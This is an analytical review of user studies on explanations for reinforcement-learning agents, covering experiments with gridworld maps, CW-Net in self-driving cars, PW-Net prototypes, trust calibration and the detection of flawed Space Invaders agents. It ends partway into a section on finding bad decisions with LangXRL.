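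### Learning what an agent avoids

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* tested whether people can learn a single fact about an agent from an explanation and use it in a new place. The agent, a red triangle, had to reach a green square on a small map with other colored shapes. Only one kind of these other shapes was dangerous to the agent, but participants didn't know which. They predicted whether the agent would go up or down on each of three maps.

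Whichever direction a participant predicted on the first map, the software made the shapes on that route dangerous, so the agent went the other way. Everyone therefore began with a wrong prediction, and a lucky first guess could not help anyone later. The dangerous shape stayed the same on the other two maps.

After each prediction, participants saw where the agent went. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation. In the experiential explanation, participants read, for example, that going down would take the agent through a region with dangerous blue obstacles nearby, so going up felt safer. The other explanations were a heatmap of how much future reward the agent expected at each position, and a comparison of the average action values along the two routes.

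To produce the experiential explanation, the researchers train an extra model for each source of reward while the agent itself is learning. Each model estimates how strongly its source c affects an action:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

Here r_c is the immediate reward from that source, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. This is the usual way to learn an action value, except that each model covers only one source and ignores the reward's sign. The method then simulates the agent's route and the route the user expected, averages each model's estimates along each route, and describes the differences in words.

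| What participants saw after each map | People | Second map correct | Third map correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's choice and experiential explanation | 21 | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Agent's choice and average action values | 21 | 81% | 81% | 67% |
| Agent's choice and heatmap | 19 | 79% | 79% | 63% |
| Agent's choice only | 20 | 75% | 70% | 55% |

Guessing would get both maps right 25% of the time, but 55% of people who saw only the agent's choice got both right, presumably because many of them worked out from its route which shape it was avoiding. The experiential explanation raised this to 86%, a significant improvement. Its lead over the other two explanations was not significant. With the experiential explanation, 18 people out of 21 got both maps right, compared with 14 with the action values.

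Participants' reasons for their predictions support the idea that the words helped. In the experiential group, 71% referred to the kinds of information in the explanation, such as colored objects and danger, compared with 21% in the heatmap group and 28% in the action-value group. People in those two groups often relied on the agent's earlier behavior instead.

This is good evidence that people can apply a concept learned on one map to another. But participants only had to learn the color of the dangerous shape, which the explanation gave them. No group received just the sentence "the agent avoids blue squares", which might have worked as well, so the study provides little evidence about whether the more elaborate comparison of routes was necessary.

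"Dangerous blue obstacle" is a full concept because it names an object and connects it to the agent's goal. People have to supply these names by labeling each source of reward. The explanation is also only approximately faithful. When the researchers added up the positive influences and subtracted the negative ones, the result matched the agent's actual move 72% of the time, and 83% of the time in states where at least one influence was strong.

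The researchers also built explanations for an agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, where the agent must collect materials and make tools before it can dig up a diamond. They report how closely the extra models matched the agent's own estimates but give no prediction scores from people, so the evidence about forecasting comes entirely from the small maps.

### Answers that are already on the screen

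Participants in the StarCraft and colored-shapes experiments had to remember what they had learned, but those in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* could still see the explanation. The agents were a team of search-and-rescue robots, each following its own policy and seeing only the squares near it. Because no central program coordinates the robots, the order of their tasks can vary from one mission to the next.

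The method simulates many missions and records which tasks the robots complete and in what order. It then separates what always comes before or after a task from what only sometimes does. An explanation might be that two robots can complete a task only after another task is done, and that a third task *may* also be necessary. Concepts such as "obstacle removed" and "victim rescued" fit the definition closely and relate directly to the mission's goal.

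Twenty-one people answered six questions with these explanations and six with explanations from an older method, which treats each robot separately and lists only certain conditions. They did better with the new explanations by 2.2 to 3.0 standard deviations across the three types of question ("when", "why not" and "what"), which is a very large difference for a study of this kind.

One question helps explain why. Participants had to select every task that could occur after robot 2 checks the stairs. According to one explanation, the robots will then rescue the victim and remove the obstacle, and may fight the fire, so participants could copy all three tasks from it. The older method never lists tasks that *may* follow, so someone who read its explanation carefully would miss the fire.

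The "why not" questions, which asked whether a robot would succeed on a second map, required one more step. Participants had to check whether the map met a stated condition, such as the removal of an obstacle. This was a simple application of a rule that was still on the screen.

A separate experiment with 20 people compared two ways of summarizing the whole team's behavior. Participants answered an average of 4.25 of six questions correctly with a table of which robot does what and a list of rules about the order of tasks, and 3.10 with a flowchart for each robot. The questions were about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task had to come before another, all of which the summaries were designed to show.

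The results still matter to operators who use such a display during a mission, because text that omits possible events will mislead even a careful reader.

When participants have to calculate an agent's action, the screen shows even more of the answer. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained driving policies as small decision trees. Each branch tests one number, such as a car's speed or its distance from another car, and each end point has a short formula for the driving commands.

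Thirty-four people worked with three models: a tree diagram, a paragraph that put a tree's branches into words, and a neural network. For each model, they calculated the acceleration and lane change that followed from three sets of input numbers. They were more accurate with the tree than with the network, and faster with both the tree and the paragraph than with the network. The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly on any measure.

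The explanation is perfectly faithful because the tree is the policy. It also uses quantities that people have words for, although a speed threshold is very different from a concept such as "approaching a stopped vehicle". But, as with the Ms. Pacman tree that Qian and colleagues tested, a participant could get every answer right by following the tree, without thinking about the agent.

Two other results suggest that participants were following a procedure rather than building a mental model of a driver. Some participants also saw a picture of the traffic, which should help anyone thinking about what a car will do, but it didn't improve their accuracy. Participants also didn't get better with practice. They were most accurate and fastest on the first set of numbers. Paleja and colleagues suggest that people grew tired or that the first set was easier, because it came from an early moment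 with fewer cars nearby. In a test of forecasting, participants would have predicted what the car would do in a new traffic scene without seeing the tree.

Most of these experiments used simple templates to write the explanations. Language models can now write more fluent ones. People may find these easier to use, or may be too easily persuaded by them. Hong and Roth's experiment gives some reason for optimism, but its participants predicted a language model's yes-or-no answers. The benefit may not carry over to an agent whose choices depend on outcomes it predicts many steps ahead.

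### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The participants in these experiments were not experts in the agent's task. In the main study with experts, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and became far stronger than any human player. They looked for concepts that people might not yet have but could learn.

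The researchers taught the concepts through example chess positions shown with their solutions. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, the participants were the grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. In the journal version of the study, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) report that all four solved such positions better after a learning phase than before. They describe the experiment as preliminary and small.

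If each of the four grandmasters had an even chance of improving by luck, all four would improve one time in 16. Their higher scores after learning could also reflect practice, or easier positions in the second test. So the result makes it plausible that experts can learn something from AlphaZero's concepts, but can't establish how much.

Finding the solution is weaker evidence that grandmasters can forecast AlphaZero. A grandmaster who finds it has, in a sense, predicted the program's move, but grandmasters look for the best move in any position, and AlphaZero usually plays very good moves. Someone who simply became better at chess would match it more often, without forming any belief about how it differs from other strong players. To distinguish forecasting from chess skill, researchers could ask grandmasters to predict AlphaZero's move in positions where it plays a move known to be bad.

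These concepts also fit the definition poorly. A program can detect them in a position, but people have no word for them, which is why Schut and colleagues consider them valuable. They fail Das and colleagues' first requirement, that a concept be grounded in human knowledge, at least until someone learns them. As with prototypes, the grandmasters had to work out for themselves what the examples had in common.

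## Did concept explanations help people understand a real self-driving car?

Concept explanations corrected a safety driver's mistaken beliefs about why a real self-driving car kept stopping, and they made participants in an online study doubt the same beliefs. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2024) reports both results from tests of the concept-wrapper network (CW-Net), a system that researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional developed. The paper concludes that the explanations help drivers predict the car's behavior, but the online participants made no predictions. A later version, which *Nature* published in September 2026, adds studies that test prediction.

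### How CW-Net chooses a path

In a self-driving car, a perception module turns sensor data into a description of the scene, a planner chooses a trajectory (a path and the speed along it), and a controller makes the car follow that trajectory. CW-Net changes only the planner.

The original planner was a neural network that learned from 80 hours of driving by human experts. The training method was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behavior instead of starting with one. Here, the reward measures how closely a trajectory resembles what a human driver would do. The planner repeats four steps as the car moves:

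1. It generates several candidate trajectories.
2. It combines each candidate with the description of the scene to produce a list of numbers, z_i for candidate i.
3. A final reward layer, R, converts each list into a single score, r_i = R(z_i).
4. It selects the candidate with the highest score.

The numbers in z_i have no meaning in words, so nobody can tell from them why one candidate won. CW-Net replaces R with two new parts. The first is a concept classifier, C, which converts z_i into probabilities for concepts such as "close to another vehicle", "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second is a new reward layer, R′, which scores the candidate using only those probabilities:

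r′_i = R′(C(z_i))

The researchers trained the two new parts together and left the rest of the network unchanged. The classifier learned from scenes labeled by type of situation, and the new reward layer learned to choose the same trajectories as the original planner. In simulations on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark, adding CW-Net changed the planner's performance by less than 1% on every measure.

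R′ receives only the concept probabilities, so those probabilities determine which trajectory is chosen. This is why Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful. Raman and colleagues' concept-based policies have the same structure.

The guarantee covers less than a driver might assume. R′ would give two candidates with identical concept probabilities the same score, so the planner's choice depends on how the probabilities differ between candidates. But the driver sees only the winning candidate's probabilities. A driver who sees 70% for "approaching stopped vehicle" can't tell what the losing candidates' probabilities were or how much weight R′ gives that concept.

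CW-Net also can't explain why it detects a concept. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that it can attribute a stop to the fact that the scene resembles training scenes with stopped vehicles, but can't identify what makes them similar. Their earlier prototype network would at least show an example.

The researchers also used a parallel version of CW-Net, in which the classifier labels the situation but its labels don't affect the choice of trajectory. These labels may match the car's behavior without causing it, so the architecture doesn't make them faithful. Kenny and colleagues report three road events and mention in a footnote that the one with parked vehicles used the parallel version. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), an article one of the researchers wrote for Motional, describes the explanations as directly determining how the car drives and doesn't mention this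 exception.

### Three unexpected readings

The road tests were on a closed course or a private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel, accompanied by a support engineer and a researcher. A dashboard showed a map of detected objects, the planned trajectory and the concept probabilities as percentages. According to Tomov, the planner was an earlier experimental version with notable gaps, so there were real defects for the explanations to reveal.

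The car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the dashboard showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle", and vehicles were parked nearby. To test this explanation, the driver steered the car farther from the parked vehicles and turned self-driving back on. The probability fell and the car began to move.

This result supports the explanation, although moving the car also changed where it was relative to the zone and which trajectories it could take. Kenny and colleagues also compared the concept's probability with the car's speed across their tests, and found that the relationship accurately predicted when the car stopped and started in this event. Because the classifier ran in parallel, this shows that the label was a good indicator of the car's behavior, but not that it caused the stop.

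At another location, the car always stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. The explanation was therefore wrong about the road, but it could still accurately describe the planner, which was responding as if a stopped vehicle were there.

The explanation didn't rule out the driver's belief, because the planner could have treated the cone as a vehicle. To test this, the researchers removed the cone. The car stopped in the same place, and the concept probability and speed followed nearly the same course as before. After adjusting for timing, the researchers measured differences of 1.12 and 1.6 between the two runs, compared with an average of more than 200 between random events.

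The test shows that the cone wasn't necessary for the stop. The evidence that the planner stopped for a nonexistent vehicle comes from the timing of the peak and from CW-Net's design, which sends every planning decision through the concepts. A more direct test would set the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero by hand and check whether the planner still stopped.

In the third event, the driver turned on self-driving while approaching a cyclist, at whatever speed felt safe. The car stopped every time, and the driver assumed it was responding to the cyclist. But the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout each early test. As the driver noticed this, they gradually began turning on self-driving at lower speeds.

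The researchers later found that this caution was justified. The perception module had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists and chose trajectories that would have hit the cyclist. The car stopped only because a separate rule-based safety system overrode the planner.

MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* says the explanations revealed that the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist. In the original account, however, the driver saw only a low percentage, and the researchers found the cause afterwards. The low percentage was enough to make the driver suspicious and change their behavior.

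The event also contradicts Tomov's statement that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. That can be true of the planner's decisions, but the planner is only one part of the car. Here the car braked for a reason that CW-Net could not display.

Lower speeds are better evidence than a questionnaire, because the driver acted on the new belief. But the driver also had more practice by then, and no comparison driver repeated the tests without seeing the concepts, so the tests can't show how much of the change was due to the explanation.

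### What the online participants rated

Kenny and colleagues then recreated the three events online for 120 people, divided into two groups. One group received the CW-Net explanation for each event, and the other received a generic explanation to keep the mental effort similar. Participants then rated how far they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief.

On a seven-point scale, average agreement was 3.37 with the CW-Net explanation and 5.46 with the generic one. The difference of 2.09 points is statistically significant (p < 0.001). Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation, was 1.58, and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large.

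The midpoint of the scale is 4, so people who saw the CW-Net explanations leaned only slightly, on average, towards rejecting the driver's belief. Their ratings also varied more than the generic group's (standard deviation 1.63 versus 0.89). If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, about 35% of the CW-Net group would still be above the midpoint, compared with about 95% of the generic group.

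This is more informative than asking people whether they feel they understand the car, because the road tests had already given reasons to think the driver's beliefs were wrong. Lower agreement was therefore an improvement. But participants rated only one mistaken belief, and they did so after reading an explanation that pointed to a different cause. Someone who reads that the car stopped because it was close to another vehicle has an obvious reason to doubt that it stopped because of the pickup zone, even if they haven't learned how the car will behave.

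The generic explanation shows that reading just any text wasn't enough to produce the difference, but not whether participants needed the *correct* cause. If a third group had read that the car stopped because it was approaching a traffic light, and their agreement with the driver had fallen just as far, the ratings would measure how readily people accept an alternative, not how well they understand the car. Baer and colleagues made a similar comparison by varying the accuracy of their highlights.

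Lower agreement also doesn't mean that participants adopted the right belief. A person who concludes that the pickup zone is irrelevant may still not know what the car is responding to.

Kenny and colleagues chose this measure because they had seen explanations change one driver's beliefs on the road and wanted to confirm statistically that other people in the driver's position would respond the same way. Following earlier research on deployed systems, they recreated the key events for a larger group. Asking about the driver's belief suits that purpose, but it doesn't support their broader conclusion that explanations let drivers predict the car's behavior better, because that depends on what people can do with the new belief.

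The result also depends on the choice of events. Kenny and colleagues describe the three as notable situations in which the explanations proved beneficial. In each, the driver began with a plausible but wrong belief, and the dashboard gave a reason to question it. On an ordinary drive, the driver's first guess will often be right, so an explanation can only confirm it or wrongly cast doubt on it. The effect of 1.58 therefore applies to situations where an explanation had the most to correct, and it probably overstates the benefit over a whole drive.

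### What people could have predicted

The same three events could have served as prediction tasks. Participants would have seen the car stop, read an explanation and then predicted what would happen next. The table shows the answers that would follow most naturally from the driver's original belief and from the CW-Net explanation.

| Question | Driver's original belief | CW-Net explanation | What happened |
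|---|---|---|---|
| Will the car move once it is farther from the parked vehicles? | No | Yes | It moved |
| Will the car still stop if someone removes the cone? | No | Yes | It stopped |
| Will the car stop for the cyclist? | Yes | No | It stopped |

In the first two events, the explanation leads to the better forecast. The answer about the cone is less certain, because a participant might reasonably suspect that the planner had mistaken the cone for a vehicle. Even so, a participant who relied on the explanation would have been more likely to answer correctly than one who shared the driver's belief.

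In the cyclist event, the explanation leads to a worse forecast than the driver's mistaken belief that the planner responded to cyclists. A participant who saw a probability below 1% would have good reason to expect the car to keep going, but the safety system stopped it every time. The driver's belief leads to the correct forecast because a planner that responded to cyclists would also have stopped the car.

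A study that scored only predictions of stopping would have counted the explanation as harmful here, although it made the driver safer. To score this event properly, researchers would need to ask both whether the car will stop and whether the planner would stop it without help. The second question matters because a driver who knows that the planner ignores cyclists won't depend on it if the backup fails.

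A prediction also has to come in time to be useful. Across the road tests, the car tended to slow down when the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" rose above 50%, so a driver watching the dashboard could have used that reading as a warning. But none of the three events required the driver to predict the car's behavior from a single reading while it was moving. The driver had seen the car stop in the same place several times, and had time between runs to think about the percentages and arrange a test. Engineers work this way, but a person in traffic usually has only one chance to predict what the car will do.

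### How often the concepts were wrong

CW-Net was poor at detecting concepts in scenes it had not seen during training. Its average accuracy was 54%. On average, 23% of its detections were correct (precision), and it detected 77% of the concepts that were present (recall). Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.31.

These scores compare the concepts with the scene labels, not with the planner's behavior. A false detection can still help someone predict the car, as it did at the traffic cone. The driver there needed to know what the planner was responding to, rather than what was on the road. If the classifier had correctly reported no stopped vehicle while the planner braked as if there were one, the explanation would not have helped the driver predict the braking.

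Kenny and colleagues similarly argue that detection failures are informative. In the standard version of CW-Net, a wrong concept feeds into the choice of trajectory, so it can reveal a defect in the planner. They suggest that engineers could use such failures to find gaps in the training data.

This reply works well for the cone, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. With a precision of 23%, most detections are false, and many of them may have little effect on the car. A driver can't tell from the percentage alone which false detections will make the car brake. After enough false detections that don't affect the car, the driver may stop paying attention to the dashboard.

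The reply also doesn't apply to the parallel version. Wrong labels there don't affect the trajectory, so they may show only that the classifier is bad.

Missed concepts are even harder to interpret, as the cyclist event shows. Kenny and colleagues suggest that CW-Net may have missed the cyclist because the training data had too few scenes with cyclists, or because a training technique meant to help with rare cases didn't work. But they also report that the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists, in which case adding more of these scenes alone wouldn't have solved the problem. The low reading indicated that something was wrong but left the engineers with several possible faults to investigate.

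### The studies in the published version

MIT News reports that the *Nature* version includes larger online studies based on real driving situations from Las Vegas, and that CW-Net's explanations significantly improved participants' predictions of how a self-driving car would behave. This result is much more relevant than the 2024 version's ratings to whether concept explanations help people predict an agent's actions.

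*MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, an article in the newsletter The Rundown, describes two studies. One involved nine experts from Motional and 30 people without expertise. The other, on situational awareness (understanding what is happening around you and what is about to happen), analyzed answers from 99 participants who had passed attention checks. It compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. Participants predicted what the car would do better with the concept explanations, including during surprising events.

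Speed and steering are a more demanding comparison than a generic explanation because they give people information about the car that they can use to predict what it will do. For example, a car that is already slowing down will probably continue to slow down. If people predict better with concepts than with speed and steering, that suggests they learned something from the concepts that they couldn't work out from the car's movement.

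Neither MIT News nor The Rundown gives the size of the improvement, the wording of the questions or the score people would get by guessing. That score could be high, because a car on a clear road usually keeps going.

According to The Rundown, a person was driving the car when the researchers collected the public-road recordings for the 99-person study. If participants predicted the car's actual movements, they were predicting a human driver, and the concepts helped because they described the traffic. That could happen even if the planner had a serious defect, since a good description of the traffic helps people predict any competent driver. The study would show that the explanations improved people's mental models of the planner only if the correct answer was the trajectory the planner would have chosen.

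The researchers' project page, as reported by The Rundown, describes CW-Net as a proof of concept tested in a limited number of scenarios and with one type of planner. It also notes that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a display in a production car would have to avoid distracting them. In the cone event, the probability of a stopped vehicle peaked only shortly before the car stopped, which would leave a driver in traffic little time to look down, read the percentage and decide what to do.

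## Do concept explanations help people foresee failures and adjust their trust?

Little direct evidence shows that concept explanations help people foresee an agent's failures or trust it only as far as it deserves. In one encouraging example from road tests of CW-Net, a low reading for "close to cyclist" led the safety driver to slow down, but this involved only one driver and one defect. Most of the larger experiments used related kinds of explanation, such as labeled example situations or generated images, and in some of them participants could score well without understanding the agent.

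### Measuring trust calibration

Trust is calibrated when people think an agent is about as reliable as it actually is, so increasing trust helps only if they trusted it too little before. Yet according to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, most studies of trust aim to increase it. The survey also distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. For example, a driver may distrust a car's planner and still leave it switched on.

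A simple way to measure calibration is to ask people for the probability that the agent will succeed, average their forecasts, and subtract the agent's success rate. If the average forecast is 80% and the agent succeeds 50% of the time, people overtrust it by 30 percentage points.

This measure can improve without people learning anything about which agents to trust. Suppose participants judge a good agent and a bad one equally often, and an explanation makes them more pessimistic about both (the numbers are invented):

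| Agent | Actual success rate | Forecast without explanation | Forecast with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| Bad | 20% | 70% | 40% |
| Average | 50% | 80% | 50% |

With the explanation, the average forecast matches the average success rate. But people still predict a gap of only 20 points between two agents whose success rates differ by 60 points. Their forecast for the good agent also gets worse, going from 10 points too high to 20 points too low.

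Scoring each forecast by its squared error, (p − y)², doesn't fully solve this problem. For an agent that succeeds with probability q, a forecast of p has an expected squared error of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Averaged over the two agents, this falls from 0.29 to 0.20 when people receive the explanation. The 0.09 improvement is the square of the 30-point overtrust that the explanation removed. A label warning that these agents fail half the time could have produced the same improvement.

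Researchers therefore also need to measure discrimination, here the gap between people's forecasts for the good agent and the bad one. The survey describes another approach, which is to count separately how often people trust appropriately, too much and too little. In the example, that count would show that people had begun to undertrust the good agent.

### How PW-Net chooses actions from examples

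Kenny, Tucker and Shah tested trust calibration with the prototype-wrapper network (PW-Net), the system from their 2023 paper that bases an agent's choices on example situations. Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, describe how it works:

1. The original agent's encoder turns the state s into a list of numbers, z.
2. For each action i and each of its prototypes j, a small trained layer converts z into z_ij, a version of the state that the network can compare with that prototype.
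3. The network scores the similarity between z_ij and the prototype p_ij as log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where d is the distance between them and ε is a very small number.
4. It multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results for each action: a′_i = Σ_j W′_ij sim(z_ij, p_ij).

If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a distance of 1 scores 0.69 and a distance of 3 scores 0.11. The closest examples therefore have by far the most influence on what the agent does.

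People choose the prototypes and the weights. Training adjusts only the layers in step 2, so that the network copies the original agent's actions. In a car-racing game, Borzillo and colleagues measured an average reward of 218.6 for PW-Net and 218.4 for the original agent, so the explanations did not reduce performance.

PW-Net's explanations are faithful in the same limited sense as CW-Net's, because the similarity scores determine the action. The viewer can see which example the current state resembles, but not how the trained layers compute that resemblance.

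The code documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, describes the prototypes as representing common driving concepts: "right turn", "left turn", "accelerate" and "brake". If the current state most resembles the examples for "left turn" and "accelerate", the car steers left and speeds up.

These labels make prototypes similar to concepts, but "brake" describes an action. The viewer still has to guess from the picture which property of the situation calls for braking. "Sharp bend ahead" would be a concept, and someone who read it would know what to look for in the next scene.

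Research on image classifiers suggests that this difference matters. In the user study in *This Looks Like Those* (2023), people who saw each prototype as a single image, the usual form, were right 51.5% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 62.1% when several images illustrated each prototype, presumably because people could work out what a prototype stood for from what the images had in common.

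Kenny et al. report that PW-Net led to better trust calibration and task performance than both standard explanation methods and an agent without explanations. The comparison with other methods makes it less likely that just any explanation would have produced the benefit. Vamshi and Yang describe the study as showing that human-chosen prototypes help people predict both successes and failures. If so, the prototypes did more than make people generally cautious. The result supports concept explanations only indirectly, since participants learned from pictures as well as words.

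### When every unfamiliar scene is a failure

Vamshi and Yang's own study, from March 2026, tested whether prototypes that a program selects have a similar effect. One group of 25 people saw the selected prototypes for the car-racing agent. Another group of 25 saw a text saying that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available.

Both groups then looked at 20 scenes and rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely. Ten scenes came from the standard game, in which the car had trained, and it drove safely in all of them. The other ten were out-of-distribution (unlike the situations in training). They came from a modified game with new road types and red obstacles, and the car failed in all of them.

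The two groups rated the familiar scenes similarly. In the unfamiliar scenes, people who had seen prototypes gave lower, more accurate safety ratings, while the other group tended to overestimate the car's safety. Vamshi and Yang conclude that prototypes help people anticipate failures.

The design can't support that conclusion, because novelty and failure always occurred together. A participant who assumed that anything unfamiliar was unsafe would have been right about all 20 scenes without knowing anything about how the car drives. A balanced set of scenes would separate this general suspicion from knowledge of the agent:

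| Type of scene | Number in the study | Number in a balanced version |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, car drives safely | 10 | 5 |
| Familiar, car fails | 0 | 5 |
| Unfamiliar, car drives safely | 0 | 5 |
| Unfamiliar, car fails | 10 | 5 |
| Correct answers from "unfamiliar means unsafe" | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The prototypes may even have encouraged this suspicion. They were real screens from the car's recorded play, so they showed participants what an ordinary track looks like and made it easier to notice that a red obstacle was out of place. Noticing this is useful because agents often fail in conditions they haven't trained for. But participants might have learned to spot it equally well from any handful of training screenshots, whether or not the agent used them to make decisions.

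Another difficulty is that the other group read about millions of simulations, which could make people more confident in the car. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore come from this reassurance rather than from insight gained from the explanations.

Vamshi and Yang present the ratings only as plots and report no significance test for the difference between the groups. With 25 people in each group, the averages would have to differ by about 0.57 standard deviations to be significant at the usual 5% level. The advantage in unfamiliar scenes may be that large, but the paper doesn't establish that it is.

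The user study in *xSRL* (2024), which tested explanations of an agent's behavior in risky states, has a similar problem. Participants watched an agent succeed in normal conditions, fail under attack, and succeed under attack after the researchers added a safety mechanism. Among other questions, they had to say whether the agent would reach its goal safely in two scenarios, one with the mechanism and one without. If they knew which scenario was which, they could answer from the videos alone.

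*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) asked participants to judge whether a user's feedback had improved an agent, a task that doesn't reward suspicion alone. Most people assumed by default that feedback always helps. The study compared four ways of presenting the old and new versions side by side. Demonstrations that emphasized a salient contrast between the two versions counteracted this assumption and improved trust calibration. These explanations contained no concepts, but the result shows that people can learn to adjust their trust when they see where an agent's behavior has changed.

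### Explaining a failure after it happens

The coffee experiment in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* tested diagnosis, not forecasting, but the results for its four scenarios show where explanations helped people find the cause of a failure:

| What the researchers did | Correct with explanation (of 37) | Correct without explanation (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 10 (27%) | 1 (3%) |
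| Moved an object the recipe needed | 32 (86%) | 11 (33%) |
| Blocked access to an object the recipe needed | 23 (62%) | 9 (27%) |
| Removed an object the recipe needed | 31 (84%) | 14 (42%) |

The difference is statistically significant in every scenario. The explanations came from a model that learns to infer earlier states from outcomes. Given the result the agent should have reached, it generates an image of how the world would have had to look beforehand for the agent to take the right action. Participants saw this image next to a snapshot of the actual world.

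The researchers trained each agent in one unchanging environment so that any change would confuse it. As a result, the generated images mostly showed the environment before the researchers altered it, and participants could find the cause by comparing two pictures. An ordinary photograph of the original room might have helped as much, although in a real failure nobody may know which earlier scene to compare.

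The first scenario is the most informative about hidden flaws because the agent fails when an irrelevant object is missing, and people wouldn't expect it to need that object. Only one of 33 people found the cause without an explanation. The explanation helped, but 27 of the 37 people who received it still gave the wrong answer.

The researchers could have tested forecasting by showing participants a newly altered room and asking whether the agent would succeed in it. Participants who had learned that these agents depend on the exact layout should predict a failure, while those who had only become good at comparing pictures might not.

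The study also illustrates why higher trust is a poor measure of success. People who received explanations reported significantly more trust (p ≈ 0.034), and the researchers counted this as support for their hypothesis. But the agents had failed in all four scenarios, so if participants were rating the agents, the explanations may have made their trust less appropriate. They may instead have been rating the error reports, since one of the survey's statements was about being wary of "the tool". In that case, higher trust was reasonable, but it doesn't show whether they would rely on the agent too much.

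*ACTER* (2024) tested another kind of explanation, which shows how a different sequence of actions would have prevented a failure. These explanations didn't make non-experts better at diagnosing and correcting failures. The researchers point out that participants had to reason about long chains of events and connect several states and actions with the outcome. In the coffee experiment, by contrast, participants could see the relevant difference in a pair of images.

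### Picking out a flawed agent

Few experiments require people to find a planted flaw. There seems to be no published experiment in which people choose between a sound and a flawed agent using only concept explanations. The clearest test of this kind, in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), used images as explanations.

The researchers trained two agents to play *Space Invaders*, in which the player moves a ship sideways, shoots at descending aliens and shelters behind barriers. One agent was normal, but the other couldn't see its own ship because the researchers had masked that part of the screen during training. Both earned nearly the same score.

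It was surprisingly hard to create a flaw that people wouldn't notice just by watching. An agent that couldn't see half the screen played only in the other half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game hiding. Hiding the barriers from the agent made no difference, because it learned where they were. The flaw finally chosen therefore gave explanations an unusually good opportunity to help, since people might have needed only the video to notice a more visible one.

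Sixty people watched two agents each play a full game and said which one was malfunctioning. They then studied 20 explanations, ten for each agent, and answered again. Each explanation showed a screen from the game, a slightly different screen on which the agent would have acted differently, and highlights marking what had changed.

Half the participants saw altered screens that a neural network had generated to be as close as possible to the original. The other half saw the most similar real screen from 25 million recorded steps of play.

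| Explanation | Flawed agent identified before | Flawed agent identified after | Specific flaw identified after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated screen | 17 of 30 (57%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 60% |
| Nearest real screen | 19 of 30 (63%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 17% |

Before seeing the explanations, people did little better than guessing, and nobody could name the flaw. At most three people with generated screens can have switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and even then the group's improvement would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02). The decline with real screens could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Both groups had the same extra time to think, so extra time alone can't explain why the group with generated screens improved so much.

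The generated screens revealed the flaw because the flawed agent's ship stayed in the same place in all of them. The agent couldn't see its ship, so moving it would not have changed the agent's choice. The nearest real screens often differed from the original in many ways, including the ship's position, which hid this pattern. The researchers conclude that giving people no explanation is better than giving them a bad one.

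The explanations in this experiment didn't contain concepts, but participants used concepts to interpret them. For every explanation, they ticked which objects they thought the agent was paying attention to: aliens, bullets, the ship or barriers. Before giving their final answer, they saw a chart of how often they had ticked each object for each agent. Several said the chart had strongly influenced them. In effect, they translated 20 images into four concepts and compared the totals.

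A concept explanation could do this translation for participants, but it might also give away the answer. They could act on the sentence "this agent can't see its own ship" without understanding the agent. A fair test would have to describe individual decisions, such as "moved left because an alien was above", and leave participants to notice that the ship never appeared among the reasons. It should also include some pairs in which both agents are sound, to check whether explanations make people suspicious of every agent.

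### Finding bad decisions and hidden triggers

In the closest experiment with explanations in human terms, people had to find bad decisions rather than bad agents. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, built LangXRL, which tests how an agent's decision would change if it hadn't observed a particular object. It then fills in a sentence with the most influential object, the decision and its expected result. For example, the explanation might be that the agent braked to avoid a pedestrian it observed moving to the right. This fits the definition of a concept explanation well, because it connects a property of the situation to the agent's goal.

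Seven developers used LangXRL to examine agents that drove simulated cars. The researchers had overridden the agents' decisions at ten moments, and the developers had to report any behavior that seemed abnormal. They found 61 of the 70 overridden decisions (87.1%), compared with 66.2% when they used an older method that learns to imitate human-written explanations.

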